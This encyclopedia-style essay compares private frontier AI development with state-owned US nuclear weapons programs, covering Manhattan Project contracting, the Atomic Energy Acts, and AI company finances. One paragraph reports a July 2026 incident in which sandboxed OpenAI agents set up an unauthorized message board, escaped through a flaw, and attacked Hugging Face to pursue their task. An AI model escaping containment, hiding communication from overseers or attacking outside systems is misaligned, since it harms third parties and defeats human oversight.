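# Private corporate development of frontier AI compared with state-controlled nuclear weapons programs

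## What is being compared, and why

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. In the United States, private companies build these models with money from investors and customers, and sell the results to the public. The U.S. government ordered, paid for and owned the first nuclear weapons, and kept them secret. Scholars, officials and journalists still compare AI to nuclear weapons to explain it, because leading figures in both fields have warned that their technology could destroy whole societies.

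### The Manhattan Project and the Atomic Energy Commission

The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of the uranium atom, in December 1938. Eight months later Albert Einstein, with help from the physicist Leo Szilard, wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt that a chain reaction might lead to powerful bombs. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events* dates Roosevelt's approval of bomb production to January 1942. That August the Army Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District, which gave the Manhattan Project its name. Under General Leslie Groves the project separated uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made plutonium at Hanford, Washington, and designed the weapons at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Its scientists tested a plutonium bomb on July 16, 1945. American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on August 6 and a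 plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later.

The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and had spent $2.2 billion by the end of World War II, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work*. Most Americans learned that it existed only after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

President Harry Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946, and at the start of 1947 the Army handed the entire nuclear program to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. As the Cold War deepened, the Commission added plants in Kentucky, Ohio, South Carolina, Colorado and Texas, and a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. In 1974, President Gerald Ford signed a law that abolished the Commission and divided its work between the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Energy Research and Development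 Administration (U.S. Department of Energy, 2025).

### The companies and their models

A frontier AI company trains large models on text, images and computer code, then sells access to the models. Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. The main American companies are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, with its DeepMind laboratory; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI. Their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, which publishes weights for anyone to download.

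Some writers define frontier AI partly by its danger. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) follows earlier work on regulation and uses the term for highly capable models whose abilities could put public safety at severe risk. This definition covers mostly the same models as one based on capability alone, though a model could be the most capable of its day and still not pose such a risk.

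Several of the companies say they are working toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) defines AGI more strictly, as AI that performs at least at human level in every cognitive domain. Superintelligence goes beyond AGI, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

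By late 2026, people use the models to answer questions and also run them as agents, which pursue a task over many steps and write and run software as they go. A 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, an American national-security journal, reports that Anthropic first shared its Claude Mythos 5 model with a limited group so that trusted users could patch security weaknesses, and that OpenAI delayed releasing its most advanced model. The essay also describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI was testing agents in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment that should have had no internet connection. The agents set up an unauthorized message board, sent more than 70,000 messages and files, found a flaw that let them out, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for their task.

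People dispute whether any existing model is AGI, partly because there is no agreed test for it. *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (Martin and Halina, 2019) noted that researchers could not agree on how they would recognize AGI.

### How the comparison arose

Defense intellectuals were civilian scholars who advised the US government on nuclear strategy during the Cold War, often from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Albert Wohlstetter, one of the best known, said he was drawn to RAND because it gave researchers enormous freedom, according to ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*. Another, Herman Kahn, became famous for "thinking about the unthinkable", which meant working through how a nuclear war might go.

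AI strategists analyse how companies or governments should act given the risk of catastrophe from AI, and some openly model themselves on the defense intellectuals. Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper invokes Kahn by name and adapts mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which any nuclear attack would bring one in return, into a standoff in which rival states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. Jason Matheny, speaking as RAND's president in ChinaTalk's *RAND's Matheny on AI X Risk and Bureaucracy*, said that if he had a free year he would study guardrails for AI comparable to those for nuclear technology.

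Critics see the same lineage but view it less favorably. O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* traces talk of superintelligence back to RAND and argues that analysts there learned to treat intelligence as pure calculation, detached from culture and politics. The NonZero Newsletter complains instead that people in the atomic age thought creatively about what the bomb meant for security, whereas the age of AI seems so far to be producing roughly the opposite.

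Officials drew the comparison by invoking the Manhattan Project. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended in 2024 a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The historian Alex Wellerstein, in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, tracked the phrase in a large collection of digitized books and found that it was rare during the Cold War and became increasingly common after the Soviet Union fell. Advocates have since asked for Manhattan Projects for cancer, solar power and nutritional supplements. Most of these appeals use the phrase to mean little more than a large government investment. Wright applied it to a race led mainly by private companies, which suggests that the label is now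 used loosely.

The comparison has become a small scholarly field. Hatz reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. She found that the comparison is often useful to writers even if the two technologies are not alike, because it gives them a vocabulary for strategy, provides warnings about what failed, and makes radical proposals acceptable to discuss. Convenience is another reason for the comparison. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) defends relying on nuclear arms control partly on the ground that AI researchers already share intuitions about deterrence.

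The clearest similarity between the two cases is the size of the stakes. In May 2023, hundreds of prominent people in AI signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), objects that the statement encourages the kind of all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race more dangerous. The paper suggests nuclear winter, with its uncertain and cascading effects, as a better analogy for AI risk than nuclear attack.

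The other common feature is a shortage of evidence. No one has fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so the defense intellectuals had to reason from models and games. Similarly, Hendrycks and colleagues point out that nobody can repeatedly test the later stages of AI systems designing their own successors without risking disaster. But the nuclear strategists had the example of Hiroshima, which had shown everyone what a single bomb does to a city. Several works in Hatz's review observe that no comparable event has produced agreement about the dangers of AI.

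### The institutional difference and the technical ones

The US government owned the nuclear weapons that defense intellectuals advised it on, but it does not own the AI models that strategists advise it on today. Even if a strategist persuades an official, the government may have to bargain with the companies that own the models or pass laws governing them. An article in Mint calls this difference the most crucial fact about the two undertakings and says it makes them polar opposites, because the US government started the atomic project, oversaw it, and understood the science and technology involved.

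The difference affects theory as well as practice. Iskander Rehman, in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, observes that deterrence theory matured in a world of unitary states with tight control over arsenals they could physically count. Private companies with their own goals do not fit that theory easily. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that engineers still judge safety-critical and defense systems against thresholds for acceptable risk set by Cold War analyses of nuclear systems, whereas AI companies and AI-safety organizations have been advocating their own.

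This institutional difference is separate from the differences between the technologies themselves, though lists of reasons why AI is unlike the bomb tend to mix the two. AI models would still be software that a thief could copy if a government owned every AI laboratory, and plutonium would still be scarce if a private firm owned the plant that produced it.

The four technical differences that matter most here are in use, materials, detection and copying. A bomb explodes, while AI, like electricity, has applications across the whole economy. A nuclear weapon needs uranium-235 or plutonium. By Wellerstein's figures, Hanford and Oak Ridge, which produced these materials, took around 80% of the Manhattan Project's spending, while Los Alamos, which designed the bomb, took only 4%. AI also depends on a scarce input, the advanced chips used to train models, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare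 directly to uranium. But chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and once a model's weights are released, anyone who has them can copy them, which has no close nuclear equivalent.

Martin and Halina argue that the Manhattan Project could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics and faced a hard but clear problem, so everyone involved knew after the 1945 test that they had succeeded. Research on AGI has no such clear endpoint. Even if it had one, outsiders would have trouble telling when a rival had reached it. In 1949, British and American aircraft carrying paper filters picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet test, but Rehman doubts that anything similar will reveal a rival's first superintelligence. Finally, keeping a bomb safe comes down to controlling people, whereas a sufficiently advanced AI system might act against its makers' intentions,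 so they would have to control the system as well.

These differences partly explain why governments built nuclear weapons and private companies are building frontier AI. Almost no one but a government has a use for an atomic bomb, so a firm in 1942 could not have raised money by promising to sell them. A language model that falls far short of AGI can still write code and draft letters, and people pay for it, which gives its maker income and a case to put to investors. The goal of AGI is vague, which would be a problem for a government trying to write an order but is not much of a problem for a company that can sell whatever it has built so far. Scarce material also favored monopoly in nuclear weapons, since a state that held the uranium and the separation plants could keep others out. An AI company's competitors need chips, money and skilled people, and they can learn a good deal from published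 research.

Informed observers underestimated how much companies would spend on AI. Levin and Maas calculated in 2020 that an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, about 0.4% of national output at its peak, would cost the United States about $80 billion a year, and they judged a program that large effectively beyond the private sector. Martin and Halina likewise thought that only a wealthy state could provide such funding, and probably only in wartime. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that companies were already funding several "AI Manhattan Projects".

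Still, the technology does not explain everything. Nuclear fission also had peaceful uses, and the Atomic Energy Commission took charge of those too. In August 1947, builders broke ground at Brookhaven for a reactor to explore them. Congress chose to put civilian research under the same agency as the bomb, and another Congress might have chosen differently. The electrical grid, which Martin and Halina prefer as a comparison for AI, began in private hands and was regulated before it could work at large scale.

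### Five questions

The institutional comparison comes down to five questions, and the order matters somewhat, because ownership and secrecy shape the answers to the rest.

| Question | US nuclear weapons under the Manhattan Project and the Commission | Frontier AI in the United States, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns and pays? | The federal government, with public money | Companies, with money from investors and customers |
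| Who knows? | People whom the government allows to know | Company staff, and the public where a company publishes |
| Who advises? | Defense intellectuals, mainly to the state | AI strategists, to companies, governments and the public |
| Who decides? | The president and a small circle of officials | Chief executives and company boards |
| Who answers for harm? | The government, as owner of the weapons | The company, to courts, regulators and investors |

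Describing AI as private and nuclear weapons as state-controlled oversimplifies both. The government owned the bomb, but Wellerstein describes the work as a massive collaboration in which industrial contractors and academic scientists were as necessary as the Army. Public ownership also brought little public accountability. Roosevelt's science adviser Vannevar Bush warned him that defending the budget before a congressional committee would ruin the project's secrecy, so the early money came from the president's discretionary funds. Fewer than a dozen people took part in deciding wartime policy for the bomb. Soviet spies still infiltrated the project despite the secrecy that kept Congress out.

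AI company executives have no democratic mandate, as War on the Rocks stresses, but the state still has power over them. After Anthropic refused to give way over the use of its models for lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance, the Department of Defense ended its contract and designated the company a "supply chain risk". The courts have found this action unlawful, according to War on the Rocks. In a war, Rehman notes, the government might go further and invoke the Defense Production Act of 1950 to compel AI companies to support the military.

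## How the state owned the bomb and hired companies to build it

Companies and universities did most of the building and much of the science for the American atomic bomb, mostly on government sites. Under this arrangement, which officials call "government-owned, contractor-operated," the state owns a plant or laboratory and a company or university runs it under contract. The Army improvised the system during the war, and Congress wrote it into law in 1946.

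### From the president's order to the contracts

On October 11, 1939, the Wall Street economist Alexander Sachs met with his longtime friend Roosevelt to discuss Einstein's letter. Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about where to find the money (Gosling, 2010, *The Manhattan Project*). Sachs won him over at breakfast the next morning, and Roosevelt appointed a committee to study uranium, believing that the United States could not risk letting Hitler alone have an atomic bomb.

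The work moved slowly for the next two years. On October 9, 1941, after British scientists had produced encouraging calculations, Roosevelt approved bringing in the Army. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says the Army was chosen because the armed forces could keep the work secret and the Corps of Engineers knew how to build large plants. Vannevar Bush, whose civilian research office had been running the program, negotiated the handover.

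The president's discretionary funds could cover research but not factories, so the War Department hid the larger sums inside ordinary military budgets. In a wartime memo, Patterson (1945), who became Secretary of War later that year, wrote that the money was in the appropriation for the Corps of Engineers and under a heading called "Expediting Production". When the department needed more, its officials met a House subcommittee in secret session and explained the large amounts by mentioning the project in general terms. Patterson and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, both testified off the record. Patterson added that members of Congress had also heard a good deal from their constituents about the project, which had some 120,000 people working on it.

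Most of Congress therefore voted for the money without knowing what it would buy. Bush had guessed that the bomb would cost $400 million, and it ended up costing about five times as much. Wellerstein, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, argues that secrecy masked the overrun, because no one outside a small group could compare the spending with the estimate.

Groves had the highest priority rating for scarce materials and, in the words of the Nuclear Museum, "a virtual blank check". He used both to recruit Union Carbide, Tennessee Eastman, General Electric, Westinghouse, Chrysler, Monsanto and dozens of other firms. Kenneth Nichols, the officer who managed the Manhattan Engineer District under Groves, explained how they approved contracts in Manhattan Project Voices' *General Kenneth Nichols's Interview, Part 3*. Nichols signed contracts above $5 million and Groves approved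 them, while smaller contracts were signed by one of Nichols's subordinates and approved by Nichols. They did not put this rule in writing until 1944, when the largest plants were already well under way.

The contractors delivered everything to the Army and could not look for another buyer. Until the bombing of Hiroshima, most of their employees did not know what they were helping to make.

### Where the money went

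The standard breakdown of the Manhattan Project's costs comes from Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson's official history of the Atomic Energy Commission. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* reproduces it. The figures below run to the end of 1945 and are not adjusted for inflation.

| Site or purpose | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (enriched uranium) | $1,188 million | 63% |
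| Hanford (plutonium) | $390 million | 21% |
| Special operating materials | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos (weapon design) | $74 million | 4% |
| Research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Government overhead | $37 million | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | $27 million | 1% |
| Total | $1,890 million | 100% |

The total is somewhat below the Department of Energy's figure of $2.2 billion. It leaves out $76 million that the Army Air Forces spent, mostly on adapting B-29 bombers and training crews to drop the bombs.

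At Oak Ridge the government paid for three ways of enriching uranium at once. The K-25 plant, which pushed uranium gas through fine barriers, cost $512 million. The Y-12 plant, which separated the uranium with magnets, cost $478 million, and a third plant, which used heat, cost $16 million. The government also paid for plutonium production at Hanford as a hedge, since plutonium offered a different route to a bomb. A company spending its own money would have found this hard to justify, because success with one method could have made the others worthless. The government accepted the duplication because it was afraid of losing a race.

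Even so, the bomb took up only roughly 0.6% of the war budget. In 1996 prices, the project had cost about $20 billion by August 1945, by Brookings's count, while the United States spent $64 billion on tanks and about $3.3 trillion on the whole war.

### DuPont at Hanford

DuPont's case shows how the contracts worked and how little some firms wanted them. The company began in 1802 as a maker of explosives and had since moved into chemicals, inventing nylon and the synthetic rubber neoprene. It also designed and built its own factories. During World War I it built a powder works near Nashville for the government, and a town for 30,000 workers. Groves wanted a firm that could turn a laboratory process into a giant plant, and on October 31, 1942, he told DuPont's officials that no other company could do it.

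The Department of Energy's *DuPont Company* describes why DuPont hesitated. A nuclear chain reaction was far outside the company's experience, and the project would take engineers it was already short of. DuPont sent some of its best people to spend a week reviewing the research at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, where physicists were working on the first reactor. They returned with no assurance that the process would work. They thought regular production might begin in 1945 if everything went well, but the odds were poor.

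DuPont also feared for its reputation, because critics had called it a "merchant of death" after World War I for profiting from gunpowder. According to the Nuclear Museum, Roosevelt had to call DuPont's president, Walter Carpenter, personally to persuade him. In the Department of Energy's history, which mentions no call, Groves assured Carpenter that the president considered the project of the utmost importance.

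On December 1, 1942, Groves sent DuPont a letter of intent, which a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract later replaced. Under the contract, the government reimbursed DuPont's costs and paid a fee agreed in advance, which DuPont set at one dollar. DuPont also promised to return any profit and gave the government all patent rights arising from the work. In exchange, the government promised to cover any losses or legal claims.

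The indemnity mattered because nobody knew what radiation would do to the workers over time. Isegoria's blog post *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial* takes its title from Groves's memoir, where he recalled how radium paint had poisoned the watch-dial painters of World War I. DuPont wanted to be sure the promise would hold, so it asked Bush to write to Roosevelt explaining why the United States was taking responsibility for these unusual hazards. Roosevelt initialed the letter, and DuPont kept a copy. Congress later extended government indemnity to civilian reactors in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957.

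Groves wrote that the contract included the dollar for purely legal reasons. The government paid it soon after Japan's surrender, but its auditors disallowed the payment because the contract had not run its full term.

DuPont had far more authority over the work than one would guess from its fee. It insisted on complete control of design, construction and operation, and the Chicago scientists, who had expected to lead, became its advisers. There was friction at first, but it later eased. Groves was pleased with the arrangement, which spared him from settling disputes between a university and a company. DuPont built the reactors and separation plants at Hanford, in what the Department of Energy calls the largest single construction project of the war. The temporary construction camp could hold 51,000 people.

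DuPont began asking Groves to find a replacement in September 1945, the month of Japan's formal surrender. Patterson, by now Secretary of War, pleaded with Carpenter to stay, but Carpenter declined, and the company left in the fall of 1946. *Supplying the Nuclear Arsenal* records that General Electric took over at Hanford. The government already owned the reactors and the patents, so to replace DuPont it only had to sign a contract with another company.

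Four years later the Atomic Energy Commission asked DuPont to build new reactors at Savannah River, South Carolina. DuPont's president, Crawford Greenewalt, who had worked on Hanford, said he would consider it only if the company had full responsibility and Truman confirmed in a letter that national security required the plant. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that DuPont accepted the same terms as at Hanford and that Greenewalt said flatly it had not wanted the job. The fee was again a dollar, this time per year, according to the American Institute of Physics. DuPont ran Savannah River on those terms until the spring of 1989.

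### Paid contractors at Oak Ridge

Other firms took a fee, including the engineering company Stone & Webster, which designed and built the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge under a contract signed in June 1942. According to Y-12 (2012), a local account of the plant's early records, the first cost estimate was $66 million. A supplement of June 1943 raised it to $150 million, and another in July 1944 raised it to $346 million, which someone then corrected in pencil to $390 million. Stone & Webster's fee under the 1944 supplement was $2.9 million, less than 1% of the estimated construction cost.

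The fixed fee did not rise automatically when costs did, but the firm could claim an adjustment when the Army added buildings or changed the job. The Atomic Energy Commission later prohibited cost contracts in which the fee was a percentage of costs, since they reward a firm for spending more.

Paid contractors also ran Y-12 and K-25. Tennessee Eastman, a branch of the photography company Eastman Kodak, ran Y-12, and the chemical company Union Carbide ran K-25. *Economy in Government Contracting* reports that Union Carbide was still operating Oak Ridge in the 1960s, and that the University of California ran both weapons laboratories, at Los Alamos and Livermore. DuPont was the exception in refusing a profit. But whether the government paid a contractor one dollar or several million, it owned the plant and the uranium.

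The Army dealt with inventions in a similar way. Its own history of the Manhattan District describes a presidential order to control the project partly through patents. The Army required all new contracts to assign invention rights to the government, and began renegotiating older ones to match.

### The ownership rules of 1946

After the war, Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which banned private ownership of nearly everything that mattered for making a bomb, although it opens by declaring support for "strengthening free competition in private enterprise".

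The Act's strictest rule gave the Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material in the United States, including any produced later. The term covered plutonium, enriched uranium, and anything else the Commission decided could release substantial energy through a chain reaction. Anyone who already owned some would receive compensation. The Commission could let a hospital or laboratory keep some for its work, but the holder never owned it and could not receive enough to build a bomb.

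The Commission was also the sole owner of every facility for producing fissionable material, except research facilities too small to make enough for a weapon within a reasonable time. It could hire companies to run its plants if they accepted frequent inspection, followed its safety and security rules, and did not subcontract without permission. The president had to decide at least once a year how much material the plants should produce.

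Congress treated ore more leniently because the country needed prospectors. Private owners could mine uranium and thorium, but they needed a license to transfer the ore once it was out of the ground. Congress reserved uranium in public lands for the government. It also barred companies and people who had worked on the bomb from profiting from claims to deposits they had learned about through confidential information.

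The rules on weapons had the fewest exceptions. The Commission could make weapons only with the president's express consent, renewed at least once a year, and only the president could order their delivery to the armed forces. Nobody else could make or possess one without the Commission's authorization.

Inventors could no longer patent anything useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, and Congress revoked existing patents of this kind, with compensation. If an invention also had other uses, its patent gave no rights over the nuclear use. Inventors had to report relevant discoveries to the Commission, generally within 60 days. The law also strictly controlled nuclear information, including information in private hands.

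The Act allowed licenses for peaceful uses, but these were little help to an electric company. Except for small-scale research, the Commission could not license an activity that produced fissionable material as a byproduct, and a reactor fueled with ordinary uranium makes plutonium as it runs. Before licensing any commercial use, the Commission also had to report on the likely effects and wait until Congress had been in session for 90 days.

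The law permitted the Atomic Energy Commission to run the plants itself, but it kept private contractors. According to its report on 1950, the plants were working well under their existing operators in 1947, and the Commission judged that switching to government employees might slow or even stop production. It studied direct operation several times afterward and each time concluded that an experienced company would be faster and more efficient. The Commission also hoped that contracting would prepare for an end to the government monopoly, since firms were learning a technology they might one day use in their own businesses.

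### What the 1954 Act opened

Congress loosened the monopoly in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which let companies own reactors under license. The section on production plants, *42 USC 2061*, still makes the Commission their exclusive owner but adds an exception for those it has licensed.

Under the new law, a company could own a reactor but not the fuel inside. Section 52 kept all "special nuclear material", the new name for plutonium and enriched uranium, in government ownership, including the plutonium that a private reactor produced. Congress did not allow private ownership of the material until August 1964, when it repealed the rule. Even then, according to a note in the U.S. Code, Congress specified that private ownership would not diminish the government's existing authority to regulate the material or control its export.

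Civilian patents also became possible, though private ownership of weapons remained prohibited throughout. Under *42 USC 2183*, other companies could apply for a license to use a patented invention if the Commission found it to be of primary importance to atomic energy, and the Commission would hold a hearing on the request.

The government had owned both nuclear weapons and nuclear power since the war. It kept the bomb but let companies into the power business, under rules that it could still enforce after it gave up title to the fuel.

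### Was the bomb a corporate product?

Wellerstein describes the Manhattan Project as a military-industrial complex before the term existed. This is a fair objection to any simple contrast between a state bomb and private AI. Companies built the plants that accounted for more than four-fifths of the spending, and at Hanford a company was in charge of the physicists. If "building" means doing the work, DuPont and Union Carbide built the bomb at least as much as the Army did.

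Although the contractors did the work, they did not own the plants or the bombs, and they carried little of the financial risk and had little say in choosing the goal. If the reactors at Hanford had failed, taxpayers would have lost $390 million, while DuPont would have lost its engineers' time and perhaps some of its reputation. When costs rose to five times Bush's guess, the government supplied more money, so the contractors did not need to find investors or customers to keep going.

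The government also set the goal. Roosevelt and a small group around him decided to build the bomb, and the group's aim later shifted from deterring Germany to using the bomb against Japan. Late in the war, scientists at the University of Chicago, one of the contractors, tried to start a discussion of this change, but Wellerstein writes that those in power never took their proposals seriously. After 1946, the law stated that the president set the yearly output.

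By contrast, a frontier AI company trains the model, owns it, risks its investors' money on it, and decides what to build next. The companies' part in the Manhattan Project therefore does not make it an early version of today's arrangement.

The objection still has some force, because the government depended on firms that it could not easily replace. Groves called DuPont's departure "most unfortunate from the government's standpoint", and Greenewalt could set conditions in 1950 because the Commission needed him more than he needed the work. Contractors also gained commercially valuable knowledge, so even a company that wanted no profit from the bomb could get a head start in nuclear power. The Commission acknowledged in its report on 1950 that some companies were getting access to information that others lacked, and said it was trying to bring more firms into the program for that reason.

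A contractor might also gain influence over the goal by lobbying for more weapons. Hanford and Savannah River are poor examples of this, because DuPont tried to leave Hanford and took on Savannah River unwillingly. But a firm that earned a regular fee had a reason to want its plant kept open and busy, whether or not it owned the buildings. In his farewell address of January 1961, President Dwight Eisenhower warned against the "unwarranted influence" of the military-industrial complex. He was speaking about the arms industry in general, so the warning is weak evidence about any particular nuclear contractor. It does show that, after eight years of working with the system, he did not think public ownership had removed the problem. Still, a nuclear contractor could not make bombs for sale on its own initiative, so its lobbyists had to persuade the president or Congress to order more.

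### Other countries' programs

The other early nuclear powers also kept the bomb in government hands. Britain's wartime work came under the Directorate of Tube Alloys (1945), an office in a government research department, which contracted research out. Its director, Wallace Akers, came from the chemical company ICI. Gosling writes that Britain could not afford a full program while fighting for survival, so it reluctantly accepted American leadership and sent scientists to every Manhattan Project site. Britain later tested its own bomb in 1952. The Soviet Union, which had no private corporations to hire, put its program under a state directorate that answered to Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's longtime security chief, and tested a bomb in 1949. France gave the work to a public agency, the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique, and held its first test in 1960. China gave it to a government ministry and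 held its first test in 1964. These four countries and the United States had very different economies, which affected how much of the work went to private firms, but no private firm owned the weapons in any of them.

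## How investors and customers pay for frontier AI

The War Department paid for the bomb before anyone knew whether it would work. A frontier AI company also needs a great deal of money before it has a product, but it must raise that money from investors. The company spends much of it on computing power to train a model and then run the model for customers, whose payments cover part of the cost. Growing sales also help persuade investors that the next model will earn more. That model usually needs more computing power than the last, so the company asks them for a larger sum.

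### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's accounts show this cycle in the most detail, because the company had to publish them before its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock exchange. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, on October 26 and added its third-quarter results a week later.

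Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding in 2021, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026 it earned $33.2 billion in revenue, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. It spent $34.5 billion on operations, including $18.8 billion on computing power and infrastructure. Revenue from customers therefore covered nearly all of its operating costs, and the company still held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls this the most striking new fact about the company.

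Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, most of it an accounting loss on notes that convert into shares, through which some investors had lent it money. As the company's value rose, the amount it owed on these notes rose too, and it had to record the increase as a loss.

Anthropic's contracts are a more serious burden. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the company's purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About half falls due by the end of 2030. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) adds that the total leaves out $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under deals with no fixed price. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) describes two of the largest contracts: at least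 $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, under terms running into 2029. Anthropic cannot cancel most of its cloud agreements, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi.

Anthropic's income is much less certain than its bills. Customers mostly pay for what they use, so slower growth could leave the company short of cash and even in default, a risk its prospectus acknowledges, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Five customers provided a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. Buying too little computing power is also costly. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts. This spending was a main reason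 it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

Several companies that sell Anthropic chips and computing power also invest in it. When it went public, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC bought $26 billion of its stock in a separate private sale, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Amazon and Google each own stakes worth more than $100 billion. Some of the money these firms invest therefore comes back to them as sales, which makes demand for AI harder for outsiders to judge.

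### OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026

Anthropic shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after the company priced them at $83. The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier IPO. The banks handling it then used their option to buy more shares, which brought the total to about $93.5 billion, with $91.6 billion going to the company, according to Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026). The share price fell below $83 at one point but was 45% above it by early December.

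OpenAI is still private. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, so outsiders have no comparable accounts and must rely on the company's announcements and what unnamed people tell reporters. OpenAI says it ended the third quarter with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet. It also says its annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, grew by more than 70% that quarter, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026).

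People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. The report appears in Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). It conflicts with a September report by Axios, also based on unnamed sources, that put the figure near $70 billion. Without published accounts, outsiders cannot resolve the discrepancy.

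| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Basis of the OpenAI figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion | Press report |
| Latest quarterly operating loss | $0.6 billion | About $13.5 billion | Press report |
| Funds at the end of September | $131.8 billion | More than $130 billion | Company statement |
| Commitments to about 2030, nearly all for computing | $447.5 billion | About $750 billion | Press report |
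| Valuation | $1.5 trillion at the IPO price | $1.25 trillion in its latest round | Press report |
| Stock listing | November 2026 | Planned for the first half of 2027 | Press report |

Investors have begun to hesitate over OpenAI. They committed $122 billion to it in a round that closed in March 2026. In September it sought another $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, then cut the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. By early December it had raised only $11 billion of that, according to a report in The Information relayed by NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026). The same report said OpenAI was on course to spend $45 billion more cash in 2026 than it brought in, a shortfall about 80% larger than it had forecast in February. A company in this position can keep spending for some time, but it depends on investors' confidence, which General Groves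 did not need to run the Manhattan Project.

### Spending compared with the Manhattan Project

Brookings put the cost of the Manhattan Project at $20 billion in 1996 dollars, which is about $40 billion today because consumer prices have roughly doubled since then. Anthropic spent almost half that amount on computing and infrastructure in nine months.

But the American economy is far larger than it was in 1945, so spending as a share of gross domestic product (GDP) is a better measure of the burden. The table uses Levin and Maas's figure for the Manhattan Project's peak year and a US GDP of roughly $32 trillion for 2026.

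| Spending | In 2026 dollars | Share of a year's US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project to August 1945 | About $40 billion | 0.4% in the peak year |
| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure, January to September 2026 | $18.8 billion | 0.08% at an annual rate |
| OpenAI's total spending, 2026 | About $80 billion | 0.25% |
| Capital spending planned by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 | About $725 billion | 2.3% |

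The OpenAI figure is a rough estimate that combines the $35 billion in revenue the company expects for the year with the $45 billion in cash it is on course to burn. It is close to the $80 billion a year that Levin and Maas thought in 2020 was beyond the private sector, though inflation has since made that sum somewhat easier to reach. Relative to the size of the economy, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has spent as much as the Manhattan Project did at its peak.

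The figure for the four large technology companies comes from a count Tom's Hardware reported in 2026, and Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their planned spending. As a share of GDP, it is more than five times the Manhattan Project's peak, but it covers far more than frontier training. The companies also use their data centers to store other firms' files, place advertisements, and run finished models for millions of people. Some of the buildings are abroad, and Amazon's figure includes warehouses. None of the companies publishes a figure for frontier training alone. The rows also overlap, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from these companies.

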